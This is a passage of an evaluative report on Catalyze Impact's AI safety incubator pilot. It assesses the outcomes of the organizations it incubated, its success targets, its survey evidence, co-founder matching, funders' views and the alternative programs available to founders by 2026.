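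Aintelope, led by Angie Normandale and Joel Pyykkö, was more speculative. It simulates AI agents with biologically inspired mechanisms, such as fear, social loyalty and the bond between mother and child, to test whether these mechanisms make the agents behave more safely. Catalyze Impact reported that the team wanted 475,000 (currency not stated) for a year's work and hoped to publish two or three papers by the end of 2025.

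Live Theory, in London, is the hardest of the eleven to explain. Its founder, Sahil, argues that ideas such as deception and power-seeking have no single definition that works everywhere. He wants researchers to use AI to adapt theories, papers and tools to each situation. The equivalent of about four full-time people were already working on related projects, and Live Theory sought between $100,000 and $500,000 to support them. Joe, the commenter on LessWrong, had urged Catalyze to help people with hard-to-explain ideas. Catalyze's decision to admit Live Theory suggests that it was more open to such people than its early selection criteria implied.

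### The other organizations in Catalyze's total

Longterm Wiki's copy of Catalyze's website gives a total of about 15 organizations, which is roughly four more than the pilot's eleven, or five more if Catalyze counts Coordinal only once. It is unclear which organizations these are. Some may predate the pilot, because Catalyze was already helping founders earlier in 2024. Separatrix cannot be one of them, because Dhyani started it after March 2026.

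### Why some lasted longer than others

Luthien and Coordinal both built software around other companies' AI models, and the developers of those models soon offered similar features. Claude Code replaced some of Mehta's tools and removed much of the need for Dhyani's. TamperSec's hardware is probably harder for an AI developer to replace with a software update. More Light is even safer from such competition, because AI companies have little reason to build a support network for people who want to expose them. It therefore seems important to ask, before starting an AI safety organization, whether a large developer is likely to do the same work anyway.

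The organizations also started at very different stages. TamperSec and Netholabs already had equipment, while Mehta was still choosing a direction when he applied. TamperSec had something concrete to show funders, and its recommended grant was more than three times what Coordinal raised in donations. Hardware is expensive, though, so these amounts don't show how promising funders found each organization.

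At least seven of the eleven were nonprofits or expected to become one, and several of these were open to becoming companies. The choice depended partly on where they could find money. Coordinal changed its plans more than once, and Luthien ended up with both a nonprofit and a company. Selling a product was also difficult. Mehta found that investors wanted a different kind of product, and Dhyani's company had investors but faced competition from the AI developers.

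Of the two founders, Dhyani now works full-time on Separatrix with one colleague, and Mehta has taken contract work building tools that use AI to assist people or automate tasks.

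## What the results show

In its 2023 proposal on Manifund, Catalyze Impact listed six indicators of success for its pilot. It was then planning a longer program limited to technical research, so some of the indicators don't suit the pilot it ran. Catalyze did not discuss them in its later updates, and there is too little public evidence to say that any of the six was met.

| Target from 2023 | Public evidence | Verdict |
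|---|---|---|
| At least eight suitable researchers and eight suitable entrepreneurs take part | Catalyze named 16 founders but did not sort them by type | Not reported |
| At least 30% of the organizations each raise over $1 million within a year | The known totals, for Luthien, Coordinal and TamperSec, are all below $1 million | Not reported |
| Good research within two years, for example four papers at leading machine learning conferences | No count of papers; the two years end in February 2027 | Not reported |
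| Over 80% of graduates would recommend the program | Catalyze published answers to a different question | Not reported |
| Three in five participants still work with a co-founder from the program four months after it ends | One pair, Mehta and Thibodeau, is known to qualify | Not reported, probably missed |
| Participants make 20 new contacts each, on average, whom they could ask for a favor | Founders praised the networking but gave no numbers | Not reported |

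The fundraising target was too high given how much the founders wanted to raise. To meet it, four of the eleven organizations would have had to raise more than $1 million each by about February 2026. When Catalyze Impact introduced the organizations in March 2025, ten of them said how much they were seeking, and only TamperSec asked for more than $1 million. Even if donors had funded every request in full, the pilot would have missed its target unless several founders soon asked for much more.

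Catalyze's target for recommendations would also have been hard to interpret. Catalyze equated "over 80% would recommend" with an average Net Promoter Score above 8. That score is normally the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who answer 6 or lower, so a group whose members all answer 8 scores zero. Catalyze probably meant an average rating above 8, which differs from both measures it named.

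### The participant survey

Catalyze's main evidence of its own effect comes from participants' estimates. On average, they estimated that the program had sped up the founding of their organizations by about 11 months, according to Catalyze Impact. At the end of the online phase, 66% considered their time in the program at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, and 85% did at the end of the London phase.

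Catalyze did not say how many people answered. With ordinary rounding, 66% requires at least 29 answers, well above the 20 places in the original plan, so either the online phase was larger than planned or Catalyze rounded two-thirds down. The 85% would fit 11 people out of 13, or 17 out of 20. If there were 13, one different answer would have changed the result by almost eight points.

The rise from 66% to 85% could have happened even if London was no more useful than the online phase. Between the two phases, Catalyze screened partnerships, and some of the less satisfied people may have left. Those who stayed were about to meet donors through Catalyze, or had just met them, which may have made them reluctant to criticize the program.

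Surveys like this can show whether people valued the program and would choose it again. They are much weaker evidence of what it caused, because participants could not observe how those months would have gone without it. Over 200 people had applied, and Catalyze could use the strongest of those it rejected as a rough comparison group, asking whether they founded something anyway and how long it took. The founders it admitted were presumably better placed from the start, so the comparison would overstate the program's effect, but it would still be more informative than an estimate with no comparison group.

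The 11-month result also appears in two versions. When Catalyze Impact advertised for staff in September 2025, it wrote that the program had either enabled participants to found their organizations or accelerated their progress by an average of 11 months. That average seems to cover only people who would have founded something regardless, which would leave out the largest reported effects. In the Manifund version, the average covers everyone, so someone had to convert "I would never have done this" into a number of months. A few large answers can dominate a small survey. If 16 people answered and three of them said three years, an overall average of 11 months would mean the other 13 averaged only about five.

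### Co-founder matching

Catalyze Impact listed a thorough test of possible co-founders first among the benefits in its 2024 call for applications, *AI Safety Incubation Program*. Yet when it introduced the eleven organizations, it named only one founder each for seven of them: TamperSec, More Light, Lyra Research, Luthien, Live Theory, Anchor Research and Thibodeau's unnamed company.

The seven founders had not necessarily all looked for a partner and failed. The list was slightly out of date, since Mehta and Thibodeau were already working together by then. Others may have arrived with a plan and wanted advisers or employees more than they wanted an equal partner.

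The other four organizations may not be successes for matching either, since Catalyze did not say which of their founders met through the program. Netholabs was already well established, so its three founders had almost certainly teamed up beforehand. Aintelope had a legal entity in Germany and members in several countries, which also suggests an earlier start. Francesca Gomez of Wiser Human and Cecilia Callas of AI Leadership Collective both praised Catalyze's advisers and community in their testimonials, but neither said Catalyze had introduced her to her co-founder.

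Catalyze therefore probably did not meet the target of three in five. Three-fifths of the 16 named founders is ten people. Nine of the 16 belonged to teams in the announcement, and adding Mehta and Thibodeau makes eleven. Excluding the three founders of Netholabs leaves eight, or half, assuming every remaining team met at Catalyze. Pairs that formed in the spring could raise this share, but counting participants whom Catalyze did not name because they had founded nothing would lower it.

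Four months is also a short time in which to judge a partnership. Mehta and Thibodeau would still have been together at that point, in June 2025, but they separated that October. After another partnership failed, Mehta came to think that the usual advice to find a co-founder serves partly to reassure funders, and that he should have ended both partnerships sooner or worked alone from the start. He still spoke warmly of Catalyze. In 2023, Catalyze Impact had rated the chance that a significant portion of its organizations would achieve little as medium to high, and it listed poor co-founder fit first among the possible reasons.

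### How much of the credit belongs to Catalyze

Mehta gave Catalyze more credit than anyone else did. In a 2025 testimonial to Catalyze Impact, he said he could not imagine Coordinal existing without it. The claim is believable, because he chose his direction while applying and met his co-founder there. But Thibodeau was already an independent researcher working on automated alignment research. Coordinal probably would not have existed without Catalyze, though at least one of its founders might have done similar work under another name.

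Three other founders provided testimonials. Dhyani said he had no idea how to build a company or a nonprofit when he started, and had more than a year of runway within three months of finishing. Gomez said the mentors' feedback would not have been possible outside the program, and that Wiser Human left with a roadmap, some seed funding and material for larger grant applications. Callas called the program transformational for her career and reported seed funding for a project in AI safety communications. She and her co-founder had apparently changed direction, since in March they had been planning fellowships for AI company employees.

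These accounts are specific and agree that the founders learned how to set up an organization. But Catalyze chose the accounts, and collected them before Dhyani and Mehta stopped work on their projects. They also leave out what the founders gave up. Mehta later estimated that his unpaid work would have cost close to $1 million a year at industry rates. In 2023, Catalyze had already assigned a medium likelihood to the risk of drawing talented people away from better uses of their time.

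The program contributed much less to TamperSec, since Happel was already working on it full-time and had other backers. A commenter on Catalyze Impact's announcement called TamperSec's work the most important technical contribution anyone could currently make to AI governance, and urged people to fund the incubator as well. Even if the commenter was right about the work, TamperSec's success would be weak evidence that Catalyze's program is effective.

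The funding results raise the same difficulty. Catalyze Impact reported in 2025 that Luthien had secured nearly $190,000 through its Seed Funding Circle, Coordinal $110,000 and Wiser Human $15,000. But one fund supplied most of Luthien's money, and Coordinal's main funder first declined, then agreed after an introduction made elsewhere. Catalyze can fairly say that it presented these founders to donors, but not that they would have failed to raise the money without its help.

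Catalyze had also hoped to attract donations that would not otherwise have gone to AI safety, but most of the donors known to have backed its founders were already giving to the field. In those cases, the program influenced where AI safety money went but added little to the total, so its benefit depends on what the donors would have funded instead.

By March 2026, Catalyze was stating on its website that most of its roughly 15 organizations had raised six or seven figures, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the site. That would mean at least eight had raised $100,000 or more, but the public record shows this only for Luthien, Coordinal and TamperSec. Catalyze did not list the others or the amounts, or say whether it was counting money received before the founders joined. The claim may well be true, since $100,000 is not a lot for an organization with staff to raise. But six or seven figures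 can mean anything from $100,000 to almost $10 million, so the claim doesn't show whether 30% raised more than $1 million. It is also a poor guide to which organizations lasted, because Coordinal raised at least $100,000 and is now dormant.

### Outside assessments

Ryan Kidd explained his 2023 grant in a note on Catalyze Impact's Manifund page. At MATS he had met many researchers who wanted to found organizations, but most had no business experience and knew few suitable partners. He hoped new organizations would test and audit AI models, and some would pursue neglected research that might change the field's assumptions. He thought an incubator was the obvious solution and saw no one else preparing to create one.

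Kidd had serious reservations. Neither Bos nor Kozaronek had much experience of founding or growing organizations, and nobody in the core team had significant experience of AI safety grantmaking. Kidd advised Catalyze to recruit an adviser with that experience, and ideally another who could judge research with uses in both safety and capabilities. He also suspected that the field had too few high-level researchers to start many viable organizations at once, so he recommended a small trial before a large program. Catalyze tested parts of its support on a small scale in 2024, but it is unclear whether it found the advisers.

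Kidd declared his conflicts of interest in unusual detail. Besides his unpaid advisory role, he mentioned that Kozaronek had been through MATS and that he expected many participants to be alumni too, so funders might judge MATS by their achievements. He had also co-founded the London office where Catalyze wanted to hold the program, and he sat on its board but received no income from it. As he expected, there were MATS alumni among the participants, including Dhyani, Mehta and Thibodeau.

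Kidd was confident partly because he knew Kozaronek fairly well and because Szórád had long business experience. Vincent Weisser, another early supporter, also said he knew Kozaronek personally. Kozaronek and Szórád may both have left since. If so, these endorsements are of little use for judging the current team. On his Manifund profile, Kidd gives Catalyze as an example of an incubator that aims to benefit AI safety. He also writes that he wants more public analysis of what AI safety organizations achieve and knows of very little.

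Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes about AI and has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was less enthusiastic. His guide for donors, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, includes Catalyze with "low" confidence, the lowest of his three levels, although he considers any place in the guide high praise. He doubted that the field needed more programs for individual talent or more new organizations, since so many good ones were already short of money. He was more open to an incubator, because early help can enable an organization to attract further donations. He found Catalyze's application solid but saw nothing to show that this was the right team.

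Mowshowitz saw a clear shortage of leaders and managers, which is the best argument for Catalyze in his guide. If the program teaches researchers to run organizations, it supplies the one kind of talent he thought scarce. The testimonials suggest that it teaches some of these skills, though several of the pilot's founders already had substantial business experience.

Mowshowitz's account of Catalyze's track record included Carma and Timaeus, a research organization that studies how AI models develop during training. He added that "counterfactuals are always difficult", and this is true of Timaeus, which already existed when Catalyze wrote its 2023 proposal, before Catalyze had run any program. Timaeus's chief operating officer, Stan van Wingerden, also sat on the board of Catalyze's foundation. Catalyze may well have given Timaeus useful advice. But if Timaeus is among the 15 or so organizations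 on Catalyze's website, Catalyze uses "incubated" to include some very light forms of help.

Mowshowitz had interests of his own, since he runs Balsa Research, a policy nonprofit that he placed first in the same guide, and distributes grants for Manifund. He also silently left out organizations he thought were poor choices for further donations, so the published entries tend to be favorable. He warned readers that he had not had time to seriously investigate every group.

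### Other routes for founders by 2026

When Kidd saw nobody else lining up, a founder's only realistic alternative to Catalyze was often to manage alone. By 2026 there were several others. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, offers founders a post with a year's salary, about $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders, and introductions to possible co-founders, and takes no stake in what they build (*Entrepreneur-in-Residence*, 2026). Seldon Labs was planning a second batch of five to ten AI security teams in San Francisco, and said companies from its first batch had raised significant funding. Atlas Computing had moved from technical research to creating organizations that the field lacked. According to *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026), a new group called AI Safety Founders took days to organize a two-week program that brought together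 30 people to find co-founders in December 2026. Coefficient Giving opened its first call for founders, with initial grants of $200,000 to $2 million, and people could apply before setting up an organization.

Catalyze is probably less important to founders now than it was during the pilot. A person who can win $200,000 from Coefficient Giving doesn't need a seed network whose grants were meant to start at $50,000. For someone working on governance, GovAI's offer is also better defined than Catalyze's, because the post comes with a salary and seed money. Catalyze probably still matters most to people who want to start a technical nonprofit but lack a partner, a settled direction or a research record. Coefficient Giving turned Coordinal down for lacking research experience, and it says in its call that it doesn't expect to answer every submission.

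Founders can also use several of these programs, as Happel did with Catalyze, Entrepreneur First and Impact Academy. Each additional program makes it harder to tell which one helped.
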